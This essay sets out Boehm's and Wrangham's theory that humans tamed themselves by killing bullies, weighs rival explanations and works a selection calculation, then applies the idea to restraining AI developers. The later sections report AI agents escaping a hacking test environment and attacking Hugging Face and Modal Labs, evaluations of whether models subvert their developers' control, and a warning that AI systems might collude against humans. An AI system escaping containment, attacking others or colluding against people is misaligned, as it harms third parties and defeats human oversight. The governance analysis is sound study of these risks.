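Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that executing or imprisoning criminals keeps them from passing on their bad qualities. He added that "violent and quarrelsome men often come to a bloody end." But Del Savio and Mameli point out that he did not connect this with domestication, which he thought required a breeder.

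More than a century later, Boehm traced the origin of human morality to such killings. In his account, males in the middle Pleistocene began to band together and kill alphas who would not stop bullying them. An alliance that could safely kill the strongest member of a group could kill anyone else too, so selfish and troublesome people were now in danger. Wrangham compares cooperative behavior under these conditions to a tax that people impose on themselves to avoid something worse.

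Boehm thought foragers executed bullies to be rid of them, not to breed gentler descendants. But people in each generation wanted the same thing, so selection kept pushing in the same direction. Del Savio and Mameli call this political selection, selection that results from people's desires about how their community should work.

Wrangham adopted Boehm's mechanism and tried to explain why it had not tamed chimpanzees, which also kill members of their own groups. He thinks the difference is what he calls targeted conspiratorial killing, in which several members of a group agree in advance to kill a particular member, and that humans are the only vertebrates that do this. He estimates that it has been shaping human temperament for at least 12,000 generations.

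### Why planning makes killing cheap

Conspirators can take a strong man by surprise, before he can fight back or gather allies. Their agreement also protects the killer afterward, because a man who kills without the group's agreement may look like the next threat. Wrangham suggests that killing a bully can be safer than giving him a milder punishment, because he could take revenge if he lived.

Planning of this kind requires language. A conspirator has to tell someone whom he wants to kill and why, find out whether the other person agrees, and arrange a time and place. Chimpanzees can raid a neighboring community without discussing it because every stranger is a target and every raider knows which side he is on. Within a group, potential killers first have to agree on the victim and on who will help.

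Wrangham also uses planning to explain why executions could reduce reactive aggression without reducing proactive aggression. An alpha keeps his position by responding violently to challengers, so a coalition that kills alphas tends to remove hot-tempered men. The killers, who need patience and foresight, survive to have more children.

This works less well for bullies who make calculated threats. The Netsilik shaman who demanded sex with two girls was not losing his temper, so killing men like him should also have selected against proactive aggression.

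Violent men can also conspire. Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, ask why an aggressive man who could not control a band alone would not team up with a few violent "brothers" who protected one another. Wrangham's argument seems to require that victims of bullying find allies more easily than bullies do. That is plausible when one man has wronged almost everyone, but language doesn't guarantee it.

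The timing is also a problem. Kimbrough and colleagues cite linguists who think that human language may have consisted of little more than two-word phrases until about 200,000 years ago. They argue that language and self-domestication encouraged each other, because people have to tolerate one another before they can talk much. In that case, something else must have started self-domestication, and executions could only have contributed to it.

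Wrangham thinks language came before self-domestication. Neanderthals and Denisovans show no anatomical signs of it, so in his view the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* must have developed better language than either group while they were still untamed. He acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody has explained why their language was better. It is also unclear how much language a conspiracy needs. Two men who already hate the same bully might manage with a name and a gesture, but persuading a whole camp would presumably take more.

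### Chimpanzees that kill their own

Boehm thought chimpanzees singled out bullies for lethal attack much as people do. If so, the attacks should have made chimpanzees gentler too, yet their alphas are always domineering. Wrangham therefore reexamined 13 severe gang attacks from Boehm's collection, all on adult males by members of their own community. Seven victims died at once or within days. The other six survived with a lower rank, some after a long time alone.

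One of the best-observed victims was Pimu, an alpha male in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania. Pimu was grooming a rival, Primus, when he bit him on the hand for no obvious reason. Primus bit Pimu in the face, and they fought while two other males tried to separate them. Nine minutes after the fight began, when Primus had gone, four more males arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu on and off for over two hours. Two males gave Pimu some help, but he died. Alofu, who led the attack, became the new alpha. Wrangham thinks Alofu had heard the fight and come to take advantage of it.

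The other attacks show no more sign of planning. Observers saw five of the attacks from the beginning, and in four of them the victim had joined his attackers. In three cases the animals spent at least two minutes together before the violence started. When chimpanzees raid their neighbors, by contrast, they stop to listen, sniff the ground, stalk silently and attack as soon as they reach a victim. Only one of ten lethal raids on adult males involved five or fewer attackers, compared with more than half of the gang attacks within communities.

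Chimpanzee alphas also tended to do well in these attacks, winning seven and losing three of the ten in which Wrangham could tell how the alpha had fared. Goblin, whom Boehm had known as the alpha at Gombe, was among the later victims, in a fight that the alpha at that time started alone. Wrangham takes these numbers as evidence that chimpanzees do not single out bullies. But a community has only one alpha among many adult males, so losing three attacks in ten is more than his proportional share.

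Wrangham's better evidence is that the male who led the gang was always the alpha afterward, whether he had kept the position or just won it. Chimpanzee gangs therefore reward the most ambitious fighters, and selection continues to favor them. But the sample is small. Observers knew three of the attacks only from their aftermath, and in one of those three, chimpanzees may not have caused the death.

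The comparison counts against another of Boehm's explanations. He suggested that a harsher climate in the middle Pleistocene made hunting unreliable, so people had to share meat, and they killed despots who refused. This assumes that apes could already kill a despot and needed only a reason, but the 13 attacks suggest that chimpanzees lack that ability.

### Bonobos

Bonobos cannot plan executions, yet Wrangham regards them as self-domesticated. Females regularly act together to defeat aggressive males. Wrangham cites work by Martin Surbeck and colleagues showing that the alpha male usually owes his position to his mother's support and does not necessarily outrank the top female. High-ranking males still father a large share of the young, but a male cannot gain rank just by beating all the others.

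Brian Hare, Wrangham and a colleague proposed an ecological explanation for this in 2012. No gorillas live south of the Congo River, where bonobos evolved, so the ancestors of bonobos could eat foods that gorillas would otherwise have taken. This let them travel in larger parties, where females had allies nearby and could choose their mates more freely, and the most aggressive males left fewer young. Nobody has found a way to test this explanation. Chimpanzees in West Africa may be another case, since they are more tolerant and have shorter skulls than those in East Africa.

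If Wrangham is right about bonobos, a species can become less aggressive without language, weapons or planned killing, as long as coalitions defeat aggressive males so regularly that aggression no longer benefits them. Wrangham doubts that women did this in human evolution, because he finds no consistent evidence that forager women form coalitions against violent men; among foragers, he says, men form these coalitions.

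Del Savio and Mameli think Wrangham puts too much weight on men and on executions. They mention Chris Knight's proposal that women collectively refused sex until men cooperated, and they argue that ostracism could keep a bully from food and mates without killing him. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown ostracism can keep a bully from these unless people also fear execution. That is a fair demand, but nobody has measured how executions affected how many children men had either.

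### Rival explanations

In his 2019 review, Wrangham compared nine explanations for the human decline in reactive aggression, including his own. He required each to explain why the best fighters stopped having the most children, and why this happened only in *Homo sapiens*.

One explanation is that women preferred gentler men, who made better fathers. Gleeson and Kushnick tested a version of this by comparing societies that differed in women's status. Men tended to be relatively short where women had higher status and presumably more choice of husbands. This fits the idea that women's choices weaken selection for large, aggressive men. But before men became gentler, a bully could have forced himself on women, as male chimpanzees and chacma baboons do on females. Female choice could therefore have sped up the decline in aggression once women had some protection, but it is less likely to have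 started it.

Michael Tomasello argued that foods one person could get alone became scarce about 400,000 years ago, and that greedy or violent people then went hungry because nobody would work with them. Wrangham objects that a strong man could take what others had caught, as a male lion feeds on the kills of lionesses. He also finds no direct evidence that the food supply changed in this way.

*A mathematical model of social selection favoring reduced aggression* (Ihara, 2020) found that the benefit of being a welcome partner can outweigh the advantage that less aggressive people lose in fights. This holds if people have to collaborate to live, choose partners in their own reproductive interest, and communicate well enough to achieve more together than separately. The last condition means that partner choice, like conspiracy, may depend on language. The result also weakens Wrangham's objection,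 since a strong man may gain more as a welcome partner than by force.

Hare suggested that larger brains gave people more self-control. Primate species with larger brains are better at holding back impulses. But by his estimate, human brains were notably large by 500,000 to 600,000 years ago, well before the first signs of self-domestication. And self-control alone would not make an alpha gentle, because he could control his temper well and still gain by attacking challengers.

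Cooperative breeding, in which adults help raise children who are not their own, might also have favored tolerance. But its proponents date it to *Homo erectus*, nearly two million years ago, so it cannot explain a change found only in our species. It also doesn't always produce gentle males. Tamarins, small South American monkeys that breed cooperatively, have tolerant males. Wolves also breed cooperatively, but they fight often and have a clear hierarchy.

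### Spears

Herbert Gintis, Carel van Schaik and Boehm proposed in 2015 that lethal weapons allowed weak men to kill alphas. This explains why good fighters lost their advantage, so it meets Wrangham's first requirement better than the other rival explanations do. Wrangham rejected it mainly because weapons seemed too old and too widespread. His leading example was a set of wooden spears from Schöningen in northern Germany. He gave their age as at least 400,000 years, the original estimate, although archaeologists had since lowered it to about 300,000.

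Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior*, found that the spears are only about 200,000 years old. Earlier estimates had relied on other layers in the same mine, but they tested fossils from the layer that held the spears, mainly the hard lids that certain freshwater snails use to close their shells. Amino acids in living tissue are almost all "left-handed" and slowly turn "right-handed" after death, so the lids' age can be estimated by comparing their mixture with that in lids from sites of known date. The main evidence came from only four lids, but horse teeth and the shells of tiny crustaceans suggested a similar age.

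The Schöningen spears are therefore more than 100,000 years younger than the Jebel Irhoud people, so they are no longer evidence that good spears existed before self-domestication began. But they are the oldest complete hunting weapons yet found, and people may have made earlier ones that rotted away. Wrangham also infers from older signs of hunting that earlier humans had dangerous weapons.

The new date supports his other objection, because Hutson and colleagues attribute the spears to Neanderthals, who had weapons without becoming domesticated. But it also complicates his own explanation. The hunters at Schöningen killed more than 50 horses in repeated ambushes, sometimes taking whole family groups, so Neanderthals could evidently coordinate an attack. They may still have been unable to agree on killing one of their own, which requires people to take sides. If they could do that too, Wrangham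 would have to explain why executions did not domesticate them.

### Killing the children instead

Kimbrough and colleagues propose that band elders began the process by killing the infants of violent men. For an elder who feared such a man, this would have been a much safer way to take revenge, since newborns often died anyway and other people usually attended a birth. Two words such as "kill baby" might have been enough to arrange it. As people became calmer and language improved, they could have gone on to plan the execution of grown men.

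Foragers have killed many more children than they have bullies. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, who studied the Ache of Paraguay, estimated that 14 percent of boys and 23 percent of girls were killed before the age of ten in the period before the Ache had peaceful contact with outsiders. A survey of more than 100 societies that practiced infanticide listed having a hated father among the reasons. Killing all of a man's children has the same evolutionary effect as killing him before he has any.

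But the evidence that people chose these victims because of a father's temper is thin. Foragers more often killed children who were weak, premature or orphaned, and they killed more girls than boys. A violent man might also have worked out what had happened and taken revenge. Kimbrough and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is largely circumstantial and suggest a test. If they are right, genes that promote reactive aggression should be more common in the skeletons of Paleolithic infants than in those of adults. Researchers would first need to identify such genes reliably.

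### How strong was the selection?

Nobody knows how often Pleistocene bands killed aggressive men, and Wrangham concedes that the rate is impossible to calculate. An invented example can still show the effect of different rates. Suppose that men's aggressiveness follows a bell curve and that the most aggressive 1 percent die childless in every generation. Suppose also that its heritability is 0.4, meaning that children inherit 40 percent of any difference between their parents and the average. The calculation measures change in standard deviations. About two-thirds of men are within one standard deviation of the average.

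1. The most aggressive 1 percent of men are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean.
2. Without them, the mean of the remaining men is lower by 2.67 × 0.01/0.99, or 0.027.
3. Mothers are unaffected, so the mean of all parents falls by half as much, or 0.0135.
4. The children inherit 0.4 of this, so their mean falls by about 0.0054.

At that rate, a decline of one standard deviation takes about 186 generations, or less than 5,000 years. Over 12,000 generations the decline would be 65 standard deviations, which is impossible. Men like /Twi would have disappeared long ago. So selection must have been much weaker or intermittent, or something must have opposed it.

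Executions would have had less effect if the victims already had children, or if bands often killed men who were only somewhat more aggressive than average.

| Who dies, in each generation | Decline per generation | Generations for one standard deviation | Decline over 12,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive 1%, childless | 0.0054 | 186 | 65 |
| Most aggressive 1%, after having half their children | 0.0027 | 373 | 32 |
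| Most aggressive 1%, after having 80% of their children | 0.0011 | 936 | 13 |
| 1% of men, childless, who average one standard deviation above the mean | 0.0020 | 495 | 24 |

These figures assume that aggressive men would otherwise have had an average number of children, but an alpha would probably have had more. If he would have fathered twice as many children as other men over a full life, and the band killed him halfway through, he would still have as many as they did. His execution would then cancel the reproductive advantage of aggression without creating a disadvantage.

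If aggressive men who escaped execution had even slightly more children than other men, this could offset the effect of the executions. An increase of 2.7 percent in a man's number of children for each additional standard deviation of aggressiveness would be enough to offset killing the most aggressive 1 percent of men before they had children.

Selection might also have slowed by itself. The table assumes that a band always kills its most aggressive men, however mild they have become. If a band instead kills only men above a fixed level of aggressiveness, which 1 percent of men exceed at the start, only about one man in 2,300 exceeds that level once the mean has fallen by one standard deviation. Under this assumption, the first standard deviation of decline takes nearly 1,000 generations, and the total decline after 12,000 generations is only about 1.7 standard deviations. This result is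 much more believable, but it depends on people not becoming stricter as their neighbors became gentler.

Data on the Ache provide one observed rate for comparison. Of 87 deaths among males aged 15 to 54, Hill and Hurtado recorded one, a teenager's, as a homicide by a member of his own band. That is about 1 percent, but nothing indicates that he was unusually aggressive or that the band had agreed to kill him. The two Ache men with the most surviving children were reportedly peaceful and hardworking. If that was typical, aggressive men may have had fewer children than others even where nobody executed them.

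Humans have had enough time for executions to make them less aggressive. If nothing opposed the selection, killing only about one man in 6,400 would lower aggression by one standard deviation in 12,000 generations, provided that the victims were as aggressive as the top 1 percent and had no children. But a slight reproductive advantage for bullies could easily outweigh selection that weak, and nobody knows whether they had one.

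### Who gains by killing an alpha?

Wrangham also concedes that nobody appears to have formally modeled when subordinates benefit from a planned killing of an alpha. He assumes that they always do if they can kill a selfish alpha by surprise and at little risk to themselves. But an alpha may also be useful, for instance in fights with neighboring groups. A subordinate gains only if the alpha takes more from him than the alpha's help is worth, and by enough to justify the risk. The gain also depends on whether another bully takes over, as in chimpanzee communities, because then the new alpha benefits most.

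Wrangham would like to see existing models of related problems extended to planned killing. In *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, Pandit and van Schaik (2003) assumed that higher-ranking males get more, and that a coalition can take some of it from them without changing anyone's rank. They found that mostly middle- and low-ranking males should form such coalitions, usually with partners close to them in rank. Killing an alpha, by contrast, leaves a vacancy at the top. In Gavrilets's 2012 model, helpers defend the victim of a theft in an open fight, which is riskier than an ambush.

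In *Group selection in every way except using the words*, a critique of Wrangham's 2019 book *The Goodness Paradox*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson objects to the whole approach. He argues that selection among the members of a group tends to favor aggression over docility, so docility can spread only if groups with more docile members outlast or outgrow other groups. Wrangham thinks human groups exchange members too often for this to have much effect. He also points out that chimpanzees have not become docile, even though they lose about as many lives to fighting between groups as mobile foragers do and their groups differ genetically about as much.

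Within a group that kills its bullies, being aggressive can lower a man's chances of having children. It is harder to explain why anyone would risk killing him when everyone else benefits too. If most executions were like those of the Inuit, in which a relative killed an unsuspecting man, the killer risked little and selection within groups could be enough to explain the killings. If most were like the attack on /Twi, the killers took a serious risk for a benefit that everyone shared, and Wilson's objection is much stronger.

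## What peers can do to restrain an AI developer

Peers supply only part of the restraint on an AI company, because it also answers to courts and regulators. A forager who bullies his neighbors has only them to fear. The upstart here is a company or state that gains power over the others through AI, or tries to. Its peers are rival companies and their staff, customers and suppliers, or other states if the upstart is a state. A government that punishes one of its own companies is acting as a central authority, which forager bands lack, and not as a peer. The same is true of a lawsuit that may restrain OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November 2026 over what the state called a "loss of control."

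A leading developer, the company whose AI systems are the most capable at a given time, becomes an upstart when it uses its lead to make others comply. Leading alone does not make it one, just as being a good hunter does not make a Hadza man an upstart. Few of the recorded cases clearly involve a company forcing others to comply. Most concern companies that took risks with other people's safety or competed hard, so they are better evidence of what peers can do than of what peers would do to a company that tried to dominate them.

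Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied Boehm's idea to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He proposed that many AI systems could cooperate against any AI that tried to exploit the others. He called this group a "Leviathan" and warned that its members might collude against humans. The members would delegate their power to the group in exchange for protection, which seems closer to founding a state than to forming a forager band. Nobody appears to have compared AI companies with the members of a band, so the comparison is untested.

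### Exposure

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents escaped the closed test environment, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. Four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI announced this on July 21 and said the agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

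In response, OpenAI paused some of its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development." It is hard to say how much of this was due to Hugging Face, since OpenAI might have found the attack in its own records anyway. But the attack would have been much harder to keep quiet once its victim had gone public.

Hugging Face could describe only what had happened on its own systems. The public learned the rest because OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

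In a Ju/'hoan camp, everyone can see who has meat, and people gossip about a neighbor without his permission. A company's peers can see what it sells and what it does to them, but they need its permission to see what it is building. Only its employees can see this without special permission.

### Pressure from staff

Employees can threaten to leave, and researchers are hard to replace. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

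So the staff had enough power to decide who ran the company, and they used it to bring back a leader whom the board had tried to depose. Many probably thought the board had acted rashly. They also had money at stake, because a pending sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees who own shares gain when their company beats its rivals, so they are more like an alpha's allies than like a band's hunters, who gain when nobody dominates them.

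Employees of different companies can act together. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included senior executives. OpenAI issued a supportive statement saying that AI development may someday speed up so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

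A petition that a company's own executives can sign puts little pressure on the company. The signatories appealed to the government, much as the !Kung took their worst disputes to Isak Utugile's court. They may have thought that companies could not restrain one another without help. The letter did show employees that many people at rival companies shared their worry, which people need to know before they can risk acting together.

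An earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," came closer to asking companies to stand together. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed it after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The employees urged their own companies to resist similar demands, but both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

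Speaking up also became riskier. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR had been his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI denied that it had fired the three for raising safety concerns. It said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

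Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the firings may discourage other employees from talking to outside investigators. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's safety committees that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the pacing petition. Evidently a large group could still safely agree with it in public, though three people who worked closely with outsiders were easier to single out.

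Some employees desert an AI developer. Dario Amodei, for example, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, which he meant to be more careful. A forager whose followers desert him has nobody left to command, but OpenAI hired new people and kept growing, and Anthropic became a second company at the front of the field.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks people who choose between employers also restrain them, though more mildly. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect.

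This is influence through prestige, as when people copy an admired hunter. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in believing it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that applicants may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. Amodei also acknowledges that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

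### Refusal to deal

The Ju/'hoansi refused to share meat with a man who kept showing off. An AI developer's peers could similarly refuse to sell it chips, rent it computers, buy its products or let it use their AI models. The suppliers of advanced chips and data centers could probably restrain a developer most, because no developer can train a leading model without them. But they profit from the biggest customers, and none is known to have turned a developer away for becoming too powerful.

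AI companies have refused one another access to their models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. A year later, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular coding program, on November 12, 2026, because SpaceX had bought Cursor. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI and develops the Grok models.

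OpenAI's plan had little in common with leveling. OpenAI was one of the strongest companies in the industry, it acted alone, and its target was a product that had come under a rival's control. Cursor could offer its users models from other companies, so losing OpenAI's would not put it out of business. Refusing to supply a company can restrain it if it depends on the supplier, but the companies best able to refuse are those that others depend on most, whereas a forager band requires the hunter with the most meat to share it.

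### Promises to hold back

Companies can also promise to restrain themselves if others do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

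This assist clause would end a race by putting two companies' strength behind one of them. That may be safer than a race if the leader is trustworthy, but it is the opposite of leveling, since it resembles weaker men joining the strongest instead of combining against him. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing, even as Altman publicly agreed with Amodei about the dangers.

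Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more even-handed arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test new models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. The developers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
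5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards.

Everyone would know in advance which test results call for a pause, as foragers with an egalitarian ethos know which behavior to watch for. Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to bring about a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor, or follow a legal requirement. The legal requirement would rely on a central authority. Under the other three, a company that refused to pause would mainly risk its reputation or a lawsuit for breach of contract.

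A coordinated pause would restrain a dangerous activity but leave the leader ahead, because everyone would stop at the same time. The pause might become leveling if the companies behind could use it to catch up, but then the leader would have less reason to agree to it.

Amodei (2026) took up a similar idea on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access much like employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

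Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied on X that it was a great idea, "and we will do the same," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. This was a rare public case of one leading developer accepting a restraint because a rival had done so first.

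### What the companies carried out

Anthropic began giving METR access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can redact information such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. Anthropic also engaged other evaluators and said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that exposed OpenAI's agents. If those talks succeed, Hugging Face would monitor Anthropic from the inside.

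OpenAI announced its program on November 16 with four organizations, each of which has a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will help analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

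OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo's team may interview. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organizations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes her comment and OpenAI's response that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

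These terms fall short of "employee-like access." But the assessors can publish, and Apollo insisted on the right to describe the limits of its access, so outsiders can at least judge how far to trust a reassuring report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with starting the program voluntarily but concludes that the program does not fulfill Altman's pledge.

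Peers may not deserve the credit even for this. On September 29 several AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US government that includes outside assessment. OpenAI presented its program as supporting its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's promise to match Anthropic. The accord has no legal force, but a president's request puts a different kind of pressure on a company than a rival's good example does.

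Anthropic's openness also had limits. In a separate review that began before the September pledges, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. That worry is reasonable, and it would apply to almost any evidence about how a leading developer keeps its lead.

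METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding shows how far the industry would have to change course, but it does not show that Anthropic broke a promise, because Amodei's first essay appeared while the review was under way. No joint limit on the rate of progress had taken effect by late November. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic had said earlier in the year that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to others.

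In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation with mandatory evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He described some steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily in the same direction, but wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

### Antitrust law and joint refusals to deal

Companies that act together to restrain a rival might be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, with some exceptions for monopolists. Courts are much more suspicious when competitors agree to shut someone out, which lawyers call a group boycott.

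In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who had refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The designers said they were stopping theft, but the Court objected that the guild had set itself up as "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and tribunals to punish violations. Boehm admired forager bands for doing much the same thing, but the members of a band may enforce their own rules because they have no government to displace.

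Courts have since become somewhat more flexible. In 1985 the Supreme Court limited automatic condemnation mainly to boycotts by companies that have market power or control something their target needs to compete. In other cases, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. This flexibility would do little to help peers restrain a leading developer, because a boycott by companies without market power would be unlikely to work.

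Arguing that the boycott protects the public may not help either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the defense that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. They could distinguish their case by agreeing only on specific safety tests and remaining free to compete in every other way.

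Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing law gives joint research ventures only partial protection, so the firm advises companies to involve the government and perhaps seek a legal exemption. Companies may generally lobby together for such an exemption, even if the agreement would be illegal without it.

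Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies publicly agreed to slow down together. The plaintiffs would have to show an actual agreement, since courts do not infer one from similar behavior alone. Endorsing a rival's essay may not amount to an agreement, but the lawsuit gives executives a reason to be careful about saying "we will do the same."

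There is a good case for this suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers who could not bear the added burdens. A reverse dominance hierarchy includes nearly everyone in the band, so an agreement among the three or four strongest developers would be more like the clique at the top in Gavrilets and colleagues' model.

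OpenAI, however, can usually refuse on its own to supply a rival's product, while several weaker companies that jointly refused to supply OpenAI would risk a lawsuit. Antitrust law thus mostly allows companies to resist individually but discourages the coalition that Boehm's theory requires, relying instead on the government to restrain dominant companies.

### Sabotage between states

States have no government above them, so they resemble the men of a forager camp more closely than companies do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states already limit what any one state can do with AI. They assumed that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) could dominate all the others. Its rivals would therefore rather sabotage its AI project than let it succeed.

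Hendrycks and his co-authors described a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state worried about a rival's project could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, physically attack data centers. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from a sudden bid for dominance, and nobody has to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to make the threat clearer and keep data centers away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to start a wider war.

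The threat of sabotage resembles what Woodburn described among the Hadza, where men were wary of bullying one another because any of them could kill by stealth. It is a form of counterdominance, since a single frightened state could act without forming a coalition. But Hadza men have roughly equal weapons, while only a few states could seriously damage a major AI project. Other states would depend on those few, and the state that carried out the sabotage might want dominance for itself.

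Critics of the comparison with nuclear deterrence point out that the launch of a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer red lines, set early enough for states to notice a violation and respond. A state that waits too long may find that its rival's AI can already defend itself, but one that acts too early will be attacking what looks like an ordinary commercial data center.

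Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned in 2025 whether sabotage would work and whether threatening it would make the world more stable. A state that expects sabotage can hide its project, spread it over many sites or hurry to finish. Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

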